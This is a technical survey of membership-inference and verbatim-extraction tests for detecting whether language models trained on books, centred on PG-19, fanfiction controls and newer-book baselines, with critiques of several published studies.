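| Test set | Measure | Best test with a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, Pile against late 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

For WikiMIA, a rule based on dates alone, with no word counts, found more of the members than the best test that used a model. The rule guessed "member" whenever the latest date in a passage was before 2023, and it found 52.3 per cent of the members.

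The most useful words for classifying BookMIA texts included "upon" and the fragments "didn" and "wasn", which Meeus and colleagues attributed partly to changes in formatting. Some of the classifier's success also came from recognising authors and their characters. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803.

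### PG-19 against later additions to Project Gutenberg

In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model had trained on a whole book, whereas earlier tests had looked at short passages. They used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA model. OpenLLaMA's training set, RedPajama, is public and includes PG-19, so they used PG-19 books as members. Their non-members were books that volunteers had added to Project Gutenberg after 10 February 2019, the latest release date of any book in PG-19. They found 9,542 of these in English and used their knowledge of RedPajama to rule out overlap.

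Because a difference in period could spoil the test, they kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910, which gave both groups nearly the same spread of publication years. They then sampled 1,000 books from each group. PG-19 and fanfiction cannot be matched this way.

Their test has four steps:

1. Run the model through the book and record the probability it gives to each token.
2. Adjust each probability for how common the token is.
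3. Sort the adjusted values into 1,000 bins and record the share of tokens in each bin.
4. Train a classifier on these shares with four fifths of the books, and test it on the remaining fifth.

The test reached an AUC of 0.856, and it found 18.8 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The standard scores failed on the same books:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.856 |
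| Same method without the adjustment in step 2 | 0.566 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.486 |
| Plain loss | 0.478 |
| Loss divided by zlib size | 0.436 |

The adjustment probably explains why the full method did so much better. In the most successful version, the adjusted value is

(1 − (p_max − p)) / f

where p is the probability of the correct token, p_max is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that position, and f is the frequency of the correct token in the books. Whenever the model ranks the correct token first, p equals p_max and the value is simply 1/f, which depends only on how common the token is. With 1,000 bins, the shares come close to a word count, and a classifier can use word counts whether or not the model has memorised anything. Another hint is that the AUC hardly changed between models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, although larger models usually memorise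 more.

In *SoK*, Meeus and colleagues ran their bag-of-words classifier on these books. With complete books, the AUC was 0.997 in their table and 0.97 in their text. The most useful words were "gutenberg", "ebook", "online" and "http", because the standard text at the start and end of Project Gutenberg's files has changed over the years. When they removed the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC fell to 0.889, still higher than the 0.856 of the test that used the model. The most useful words then included "colored", "mediæval" and a racial slur. The researchers concluded that books added later contain less old formatting and fewer offensive words, even though they date from the same decades.

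Das and colleagues rebuilt the two groups from the published description and searched the first 1,000 characters of each file for telltale strings, such as a web link ending in ".htm", which became ".html" in files added later. This search identified 55.1 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Comparing that with the 18.8 per cent identified by the test with the model may be unfair, because the 2023 study kept only the text between Project Gutenberg's start and end markers, where such links shouldn't appear. Using only the text of the books, Das and colleagues identified 16.6 per cent of the members, slightly fewer than the test with the model.

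The 2023 study now accepts the criticism in a footnote, which attributes the study's high AUC to a possible *distribution shift*, a systematic difference in language, topic or format between two sets of texts.

Plain loss failed as a membership test, which is the study's most useful result for anyone who uses PG-19. Its AUC of 0.478 means OpenLLaMA predicted PG-19 books no better than unseen books from the same decades. With 1,000 books in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.50. If the two groups are otherwise equally hard to predict, training on PG-19 gave the model almost no advantage on average. Kuratov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using stories written a century after the books.

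Each book's loss came from 40 random passages of only 128 tokens. Passages this short give a model little context for recognising a book, so the losses are not a clean measure of memory.

### The same check on PG-19 and fanfiction

Nobody seems to have published a model-free check of PG-19 against the 21 AO3 stories. It would be cheap, because it needs only word counts:

1. Take equal numbers of passages of about 1,200 words from both sources. Remove anything that only reflects the website, such as licence text, authors' notes, fixed line breaks and different styles of quotation mark.
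2. Divide the books and stories into five groups, and keep all the passages by one author in the same group.
3. Train a bag-of-words classifier on four groups and test it on the fifth. Repeat until every group has served as the test, and average the AUCs.
4. Run the same procedure on two random halves of PG-19 as a negative control. The AUC should be about 0.5.

The AUC for PG-19 against fanfiction would probably be close to 1. A classifier reached 0.889 on the two groups of Gutenberg books, even though they came from the same website and the same decades. PG-19 and fanfiction differ in period, genre and source, and words like "upon", "okay" and "phone" would be enough to tell many passages apart. Short passages would make the task somewhat harder. In the 2023 study, the AUC of the full method fell from 0.83 with 25,000 tokens of a book to 0.62 with 100 tokens.

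A result close to 1 would mean that a gap in scores between PG-19 and fanfiction could not count as evidence of memorisation. But Kuratov and colleagues found almost no gap, and texts with very different vocabularies can still be equally hard to predict. This may be true of the Gutenberg books, which a word count separated easily even though their losses were almost the same. A result close to 1 would therefore show that fanfiction and PG-19 are not interchangeable, but not which is harder to predict.

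The Gutenberg study also suggests a second comparison set, books recently added to Project Gutenberg. Volunteers added 9,542 English books in less than five years, or about 2,000 a year. At that rate, several thousand would have been added since Llama 3.1's cutoff, with prose much closer to PG-19 than any fanfiction. But a book from 1880 that is new to Project Gutenberg may have been in another online library for years, so the model may have trained on it. Running the vector experiment on both these books and fanfiction would help, because copies of the books in the training data and the modern prose of fanfiction are unlikely to distort the results by the same amount.

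### Attempts to repair the tests

One fix is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Meeus and colleagues did this with arXiv papers, using members from February 2023, the last month in RedPajama, and non-members from March. Their best test identified only 2.5 per cent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Das and colleagues identified 2.7 per cent without a model, by looking for words such as "pre-registered" and "MMoE". The language had changed even within a month. Papers from March were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out on 14 March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a deadline that month.

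For PG-19, the natural window is based on the date a book joined Project Gutenberg. A tester could compare books added in the month before 10 February 2019 with books added in the month after. This would remove most of the changes in file format and in volunteers' choices, but each group would have only about 170 books, before any filtering by length or publication year.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out other drawbacks of narrow windows. The result applies only to texts from just before the cutoff, which a model is less likely to have memorised because few copies exist yet. The developer may also have collected that source months earlier, in which case the supposed members were never in the training data. That last problem wouldn't arise with a model known to have trained on PG-19.

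Another fix is to remove non-members that share many phrases with the training data, since a text made up of familiar phrases is hardly unseen. Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20 per cent of their seven-word sequences in the Pile. For biomedical papers, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.506 to 0.780. But the bag-of-words classifier in *SoK* reached 0.783 on papers filtered the same way, because the filter had kept mainly unusual papers and so created a new difference between members and non-members.

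Maini and colleagues gave up on single passages and proposed *dataset inference*, which asks whether a model trained on a whole collection. An author supplies published texts that a developer may have used, along with similar texts that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute 52 membership scores for every text.
2. Use half of the texts to train a linear model that combines the scores into one.
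3. Apply it to the other half, and use a t-test to check whether the published texts still score differently from the private ones.

The method detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1, when Maini and colleagues tested it on the largest Pythia model with about 1,000 texts from each side. It gave no false positives when they compared two halves of the validation data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2025) likewise reports meaningful signals for documents and larger collections, but not for sentences or paragraphs.

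Pooling texts amplifies every difference between the two collections, including those unrelated to training. If a tester used PG-19 as the suspect collection and fanfiction as the private one, dataset inference would very likely give a tiny p-value even for a model that had trained on neither. Maini and colleagues therefore require both collections to come from the same distribution, and the unseen one to be strictly private. Old books from Project Gutenberg could match PG-19's distribution, but they are not private.

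### Why these tests cannot prove training

Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test of this kind can prove that a developer used a particular text. Proof requires knowing the test's false positive rate, meaning how often it would flag the text if the developer had trained the model without it. Outsiders can't measure this rate for a commercial model, because they can't retrain it. They instead count how often the test flags other texts known to be absent from the training data.

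Those two rates can be very different, as Zhang and colleagues show with an invented case. Suppose a model trained without a certain text would, by chance, have a loss of 0 on it half of the time and 1 otherwise, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 wrongly flags this text half of the time, but a tester who tries the test on the other texts will find no false positives.

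Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web but not on the novels would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because so many web pages are about Harry Potter. Many books in PG-19 are too obscure for this to matter, but a model could learn much of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from quotations alone.

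They accept stronger evidence, such as a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, or a random string or watermark that the owner put into the text before publication. For books printed before 1919, only word-for-word reproduction is possible.

This argument weakens the vector study less, because Kuratov and colleagues didn't need to prove that the models had trained on PG-19. Their main risk was the opposite error, failing to detect memorisation.

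### Paywalled books from before and after the cutoff

Researchers still use the old design, with extra controls. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media to test whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled text. The publisher makes parts of each book free to read, so the study could test free and paywalled text from the same books.

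Their method, DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz. They gave the model a paragraph of about 120 words together with three paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to pick the original. They repeated the question with the four versions in all 24 possible orders and averaged the share of correct answers over each book. They then computed how well these averages separated books published before the model's cutoff from books published after it:

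| Model | Cutoff | AUC, paywalled text | AUC, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

Rosenblat and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, to check for changes in language. If the older books were just written in a more familiar way, both models should have done better on them, but only GPT-4o did. This control is sensible but partial, because a larger model may also be more sensitive to differences between periods.

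That objection applies less to the comparison of free and paywalled text, since both come from the same books. The researchers expected free text to be memorised more, because it has more chances to appear on the web, but they found the reverse. They suggest that the free parts are more formulaic and therefore harder to memorise.

The small number of newer books is a bigger weakness. GPT-4o's sample has 1,977 paragraphs from after the cutoff, and the books average about 410 paragraphs, so the sample probably includes only about five newer books. With so few books, an AUC of 0.82 has a 95 per cent interval of very roughly 0.64 to 1. The result is suggestive, but a few unusual books could have produced much of it.

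### Matched sets in 2026

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that avoids most of these problems. It uses OLMo 2, a model family with entirely public training data, and covers nine kinds of text from three stages of training. The non-members come from the same sources as the members. Shi and colleagues rejected any non-member with 20 per cent or more of its 13-word sequences in the training data. They then searched the training data for members with similar word frequencies and, where they could measure them, similar dates and quality. A bag-of-words classifier averages an AUC of 0.50 on the finished sets.

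Across 18 membership tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the best average AUC was 0.68. Two tests reached it, one of which just compares the loss with the text's zlib-compressed size. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66 and plain loss 0.65. Curated maths problems from the middle stage of training were the easiest to detect. Plain loss averaged only 0.56 on text from the first and largest stage, where a book collection would normally belong. None of the nine kinds of text was books, so the figure for PG-19 could be different.

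Even these AUCs may be slightly too high, because the filter for shared phrases applies only to the non-members. A member can still share many phrases with other training texts, which makes it easier to predict even if the model has memorised none of the text itself.

Shi and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark with deliberately mismatched members and non-members. AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best tests exceeded chance on the matched sets.

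## Extracting books, with newer books as the control

Membership tests measure an effect so small that a difference in period or genre can easily hide or imitate it. In an extraction test, a researcher gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the book's exact words. Familiarity with Victorian prose might make *Frankenstein* slightly easier to predict, but it won't let a model reproduce the next fifty words exactly.

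The continuation has to be long and distinctive to be evidence that a model memorised the book. Any decent model can finish a proverb, and Pythia could finish a list of medical abbreviations before it had trained on the passage that contained the list.

### The chance of an exact continuation

The older form of the test gives a yes or no answer. The model takes its most probable token at every step, and the tester checks whether the result matches the book. *Probabilistic extraction* gives a number instead, the chance that the model would produce the exact continuation if it drew each token at random according to its probabilities. For 50 tokens, this is the product of the 50 probabilities:

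p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. That sounds low, but it is enormous by the standards of ordinary prose:

| Average loss per token | Typical probability of each correct token | Chance of 50 exact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 bits | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 bits | 87% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 bits | 76% | 1 in a million |
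| 1 bit | 50% | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 3.1 bits | 12% | about 10⁻⁴⁷ |

The last row roughly matches Llama-3.1-8B's loss on the PG-19 passages in the vector study. Faint memorisation that lowered the loss slightly would still leave a negligible chance of extracting a passage, so extraction would miss it. But a positive result is hard to explain without memorisation.

A tester can calculate p without generating any text. One pass over the passage, with the correct earlier tokens supplied, gives all 50 probabilities, so the tester can measure values of p far too small to detect by sampling.

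### Two hundred books and fourteen models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 14 open-weight models, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

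For each book, they took a 100-token window, gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the chance that it would produce the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters, giving about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The experiments took 394 GPU-days in total.

They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand attempts. A book's *extraction coverage* is the share of its characters that lie inside at least one 50-token continuation that meets the chosen threshold. Coverage of 80 per cent means that someone who already has the book and supplies the right 50 tokens each time could get four fifths of it back in short pieces, some only after many attempts. It does not mean that the model will recite four fifths of the book on request.

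Averages over the collection were tiny. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 per cent. The same model had memorised nearly all of *1984*. Coverage at three thresholds shows how far apart two books can be:

| Model | Book | At least 1% chance | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
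| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Both books were in the training data of all three models. Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from the first few words of its first chapter.

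*Frankenstein* is more like the books in PG-19. Its extraction coverage was 0.64 per cent for Pythia 12B, 11.86 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 83.52 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. As the Pythia result shows, a model may be able to reproduce very little of even a famous book.

The figure for the 8B model looks low compared with the Llamazip experiment, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 compressed *Frankenstein* to a twenty-seventh of its size. The two models are different versions, but the results can also be consistent. A model that needs 0.4 bits per token would compress a novel extremely well but have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing 50 exact tokens, far below the threshold.

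### Books published too late to be in the training data

A threshold of one in a thousand is useful only if unseen text stays below it. Cooper and colleagues used two negative controls to check whether it does.

First, they ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the release of Llama 3.1, including Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no continuation from the novel had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵. When they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with between 200 and 800 tokens of the book, one window out of about 62,000 reached 10⁻¹⁶, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

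Second, they kept the old books and changed the model. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, so it should not be able to recite Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 produced positives in four small areas, which turned out to be famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had very likely memorised them from other sources.

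Newer books work much better as a control for extraction than for a comparison of average loss. If the 2025 novels were half a bit per token harder to predict than the old books for reasons unrelated to memory, that difference would ruin a comparison of losses. In an extraction test, it adds up to 25 bits over 50 tokens, a factor of about 34 million. Correcting for it would raise the probability of the best unseen continuation from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is still hundreds of thousands of times too low to count as extraction.

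The Phi 4 result matters more for old books because Victorian authors often quoted scripture, hymns and Shakespeare, and a model can recite those lines without having trained on the book that quotes them. A tester who ran this procedure on PG-19 would have to identify the extracted passages as well as count them.

### Famous books and average passages

These results are compatible with the fanfiction comparison, because a few heavily memorised books barely change an average over PG-19. A small sample may also miss those books entirely. If one PG-19 book in a hundred is as well memorised as *Frankenstein*, there is a 60 per cent chance that 50 passages from different books include none from such a book.

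Users of PG-19 should therefore worry more about which books they sample than about the collection as a whole. A test on ten well-known novels could give a badly inflated score even though a test on ten random books would not.

Ma and colleagues studied this difference using books from Project Gutenberg. They chose 32 English books, 27 added to the site before the December 2023 cutoff and five added after it. They used each book's number of ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, as a rough measure of how often it is likely to be copied around the web.

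They gave the model 500 tokens of a book, let it write the next 30 and compared its output with the original. They did this for the whole book, 30 tokens at a time. Their main score was *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If each text has 20 distinct words and they share five, the score is 5/35, or 0.14. Two unrelated pieces of English will usually score above zero because they share common words such as "the".

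They began with nine books and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, before any training as a chatbot:

| Book | Goodreads ratings | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 413,400 | 1 |
| *The Time Machine* | 546,286 | above 0.4 |
| *Peter Pan* | 362,694 | above 0.4 |
| *Ethics* | 19,734 | above 0.4 |
| *The First Book of Adam and Eve* | 344 | above 0.4 |
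| *Rosin the Beau* | 2 | below 0.2 |
| *Science and Medieval Thought* | 0 | below 0.2 |
| *A girl and her ways* (added after the cutoff) | 0 | below 0.2 |
| *Christina and the boys* (added after the cutoff) | 0 | below 0.2 |

The two later books scored low, as expected. But so did the two obscure books that were on the site before the cutoff, and Ma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model had never seen those two or had seen them too rarely to memorise them. All four low-scoring books have almost no readers, so comparing these nine books can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of popularity.

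The full set of 32 books helps only a little. Ma and colleagues tested it on a chatbot version of Llama 3.1, which they had trained further because it would otherwise recite almost nothing. The correlation between popularity and similarity was 0.5. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95, *Alice* 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. All five later books scored low, but only one had more than a handful of ratings. That book had thousands, so it is the only real test of whether a well-known text scores low when it was added to the site too late.

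In another experiment, the models were given the first 500 tokens of each book and had to continue using only their own output. Llama 3 70B produced a close copy of all of *Alice*. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 scored lower on similarity than the plain models for the older books but higher for the two later ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that chatbot training may have brought out some newer or memorised material. It seems more likely that similarity scores partly reward fluent writing. Plain models often repeat themselves in long outputs, which leaves them fewer words in common with any book. Counting only exact 50-token matches avoids this problem.

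### Setting the threshold from unseen text

The threshold of 0.1 per cent was a cautious choice with no stated error rate behind it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, worked out how to derive one from text that the model cannot have seen. Their method is a *conformal test*, a kind of test that uses only the ranking of scores and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution:

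1. Collect N unseen passages as controls, choosing them in the same way as the passages under test, with the same source, format and length.
2. Compute the chance of an exact continuation for every control.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate α. Multiply it by N + 1 and round down to get a whole number K.
4. Use the K-th highest control score as the threshold, and claim memorisation only for passages that score above it.

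With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1 per cent, K is 5. A passage that the model has not seen, but that is otherwise like the controls, is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 5,001, so the chance that it scores above the fifth-highest control is at most 5 in 5,001. The lowest rate that a tester can guarantee with N controls is 1/(N + 1). For 50 passages of fanfiction, that is about 2 per cent, even if they matched PG-19 perfectly and came from 50 different stories.

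A result below the threshold doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage, because this prefix may fail to elicit memorised text.

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They first counted how often the model's most probable continuation matched the text exactly:

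| Length of continuation | Older entries | Entries from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | about 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

At ten tokens, the model's match rate on entries it has never seen is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. At 50 tokens, only one 2024 passage matched, and it contained older text.

Using the probabilities instead of yes-or-no matches revealed more memorisation. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability threshold for counting a passage as memorised was 95 per cent for ten-token continuations, because unseen text can be that predictable over such a short stretch. For 50-token continuations, it was about 1 in 110,000. After subtracting the false positive rate, the test detected memorisation in 1.06 per cent of older passages with ten-token continuations and 2.64 per cent with 50-token continuations.

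### Old text inside new text

A recently published text can contain older sentences. A Wikipedia entry from 2024 can reuse a paragraph from 2015, and a new novel can quote an old poem. If the model has memorised the reused text, that control gets a very high score. This raises the threshold, so the tester claims memorisation for fewer passages.

The effect can be large. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 controls. At the strictest setting, where the single highest control score is the threshold, they detected memorisation in 0.44 per cent of the older passages. When they removed the 12 controls, the figure rose to 3.06 per cent. (They make a related objection to studies in which models completed text that researchers had deleted from the training data, since near-copies may have remained.)

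Controls that are too hard to predict cause the opposite error. Their low scores set the threshold too low, so more unseen passages pass than the stated rate allows. In a test of PG-19 against fanfiction, leaked stories would make the test more conservative by raising the threshold, but a difference in style could raise or lower the threshold. The stated rate is guaranteed only if the controls match the passages being tested, and no calculation can correct a poor match.

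### A newer book by the same author

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues looked for the closest match they could find. They paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. Two of the pairs even belong to the same series. They scored every window in both books and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer one, rounded up to the next power of ten. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

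| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Coverage above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

Before setting each threshold, they removed reused text from the newer book. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which would otherwise have raised the threshold to a probability close to 1. They used Claude to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person confirmed that each passage was reused before they removed it.

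These thresholds do not guarantee a particular false positive rate, because the windows overlap and so are not independent observations, and a single newer book is not a random sample.

With thresholds this low, how well the books are matched matters again. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is about 1.4 bits per token, which means the text is easy to predict but far from recited. A modest difference in style could therefore push many passages above the threshold. To allow for this, Cooper and colleagues also report coverage at five orders of magnitude above each threshold, equivalent to a difference of about a third of a bit per token. Coverage falls to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 per cent for the first three books, so most of the result holds.

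Most of this text is memorised but cannot practically be extracted. To have a 95 per cent chance of producing a passage whose probability is 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* drops from 68.5 to 12.3 per cent. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and that the model could realistically generate.

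PG-19's authors will write no more books, so newer books by the same authors can't serve as the control. Cooper and colleagues make this point about Sherlock Holmes, and suggest using looser controls instead, such as other new mysteries or a wide range of English prose, as long as researchers disclose this. New fanfiction could be one of these looser controls. It would be a fair control for a threshold of 0.1 per cent, where differences in style hardly matter, but a weak one for a threshold of 10⁻²¹.

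### A dispute over a missing control

Without controls, even a very high extraction score can be meaningless as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd test, in which they gave a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B passages and told it to repeat them word for word. The model succeeded with 70.1 per cent of passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of passages it had never seen.

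A dispute of this kind began in 2026. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three leading models and measured how much of 81 copyrighted books the models would then reproduce. They reported coverage of up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, and single verbatim runs of more than 460 words.

In September, Cooper (2026), the lead author of both extraction studies, published a critique titled *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. It accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figures. Liu and colleagues counted a word as covered if it fell inside any match of five or more consecutive words, whereas the usual minimum in this field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A capable model can easily produce five ordinary words in the right order without having memorised the passage. The prompts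 also described the passages, so they could have supplied some of the matching words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words.

Liu and colleagues did not report running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memory. As a control, they trained the models on synthetic stories instead of real books, and they treated the resulting low scores as near-zero extraction. But GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that control. Cooper points out that if 19.4 per cent counts as near zero there, the same score in the main experiment cannot mean that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

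However, the 19.4 per cent is not a false positive rate, because GPT-4o was very probably trained on at least parts of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Some of that coverage may therefore reflect real memory, but how much is unknown. Testing a handful of novels published after the cutoff would have shown this, and without them every coverage figure in the study is open to the same doubt.

Liu and colleagues make a reasonable case that chance alone doesn't explain their results. Coverage averaged 0.90 per cent between pairs of unrelated books, and 11.10 per cent between a book and the models' outputs for a different book. In the main experiments, it averaged 35.24 per cent when the extra training used books by the same author, and 48.54 per cent when it used books by another author.

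These floors account for common phrases but not for help from the prompt, because outputs written for a different book are unlikely to mention the right characters and events. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much a model recited and how many words the prompt shared with the passage. But they measured recitation by the longest match, and Cooper's complaint is about short matches.

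Cooper also objected that the study did not report how long the matches were. A version of the paper does break the covered words down by the longest match that contains them:

| Extra training on | Average coverage | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another author's books | 48.54% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| The same author's books | 35.24% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

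On these figures, matches of 50 or more words cover only about 3 per cent of an average book in the better-scoring condition. But GPT-4o produced such matches for 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*, and no plausible control would account for that. The long matches establish heavy memorisation of a few famous books, but the averages are too uncertain to infer much about the rest.

### Filling in a missing word

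Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities and refuse to recite books, so researchers have also used tests with very short answers. In a *name cloze*, the model is given a short passage with one character's name removed and no other names in it, and has to supply the missing name. A reader who doesn't know the book has little chance of guessing it. Kent Chang and colleagues used this test in 2023 to find out which books OpenAI's models had memorised, and the memorised books in BookMIA were later taken from that work.

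Cooper and colleagues include Chang's study among those that claim memorisation from matches too short to support it. In their Wikipedia experiment, the model predicted the next token correctly 58 per cent of the time in text it had never seen. A missing name is much harder to guess than an average token, so a model should get far fewer answers right in a name cloze on a book it hasn't memorised. Testers still need to measure that rate on unseen books.

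Fanfiction would be a poor control for the name cloze, because a model can often guess a familiar character's name in a story it has never seen. A tester might then wrongly conclude that the test doesn't work. New fiction with original characters avoids this problem.

Another version of the test removes *high-surprisal words*, which a second model finds hard to predict from the rest of the passage. In "The captain lit his hymnal", "hymnal" is a good word to remove, whereas "pipe" in its place would be too easy to guess. Suppose the second model gives each of five missing words a probability of one in a thousand. If the guesses are independent, a model no better than the second one would get all five right only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A few well-chosen words can therefore be as informative as a much longer stretch of easy text. The test needs a second model that hasn't memorised the book,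 because one that had would find the words that reveal memorisation easy to predict, and the test wouldn't remove them.

A correct answer also doesn't show where the model got the text. Quotations, reviews and study guides put pieces of books on the web, and Phi 4 reproduced parts of a book that it had not trained on. Liu and colleagues found that a book's coverage rose with its number of Goodreads ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.70. They also searched two large collections of web text for the 50 longest passages that the models had reproduced from each book. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13 per cent were still missing when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Most of these long passages were therefore on the open web, so reproducing one doesn't prove that a developer used a copy of the whole book.

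This matters more in a copyright case, where the source of the text may decide the outcome, than it does for PG-19, whose books have been on the open web in full for years. To get a fair test score, a researcher needs to know whether the model has memorised the passage, and a quotation on a fan site can distort the score as much as the original file can.

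## Studies of models whose training text is known

Only Meta can look up whether Llama 3.1 trained on a particular book, but anyone can do this for Pythia, OLMo 2 and a few other models because their developers published the training text. Researchers who train their own models can also choose at random which texts to include. The seen and unseen texts then come from the same source and differ only by chance, which is not true of PG-19 and fanfiction.

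### Searching for copies

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Researchers usually check whether a training set contains a text by searching for n-grams that appear in both. Suppose a test passage reads "The captain lit his pipe and said nothing", and a training document has "The captain lit his pipe and went below". They share their first six words. If n is 5, two of the four five-word sequences in the test passage match, so the passage counts as seen. If n is 7, nothing matches, so it counts as unseen. If n is 3, the phrase "lit his pipe" would match many other novels.

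Developers have looked for shared text of different lengths. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used strings of 50 characters for GPT-4 and Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3.

Scanning hundreds of billions of tokens for every query would be slow, so researchers build an index first. Infini-gram, for example, sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. It then finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, about 39 times for 500 billion tokens.

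An index of this kind finds only exact matches, so it can miss a copy with small differences. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, used infini-gram to remove existing copies of certain passages from a training set. For longer passages, they searched for sequences half as long as the passage, starting at every quarter of its length. In a passage of 240 tokens, these sequences are tokens 1–120, 61–180 and 121–240. A copy in which only the 100th and 150th tokens differ matches none of them. Copies of old books have many such differences, because editions vary and scanning software misreads letters.

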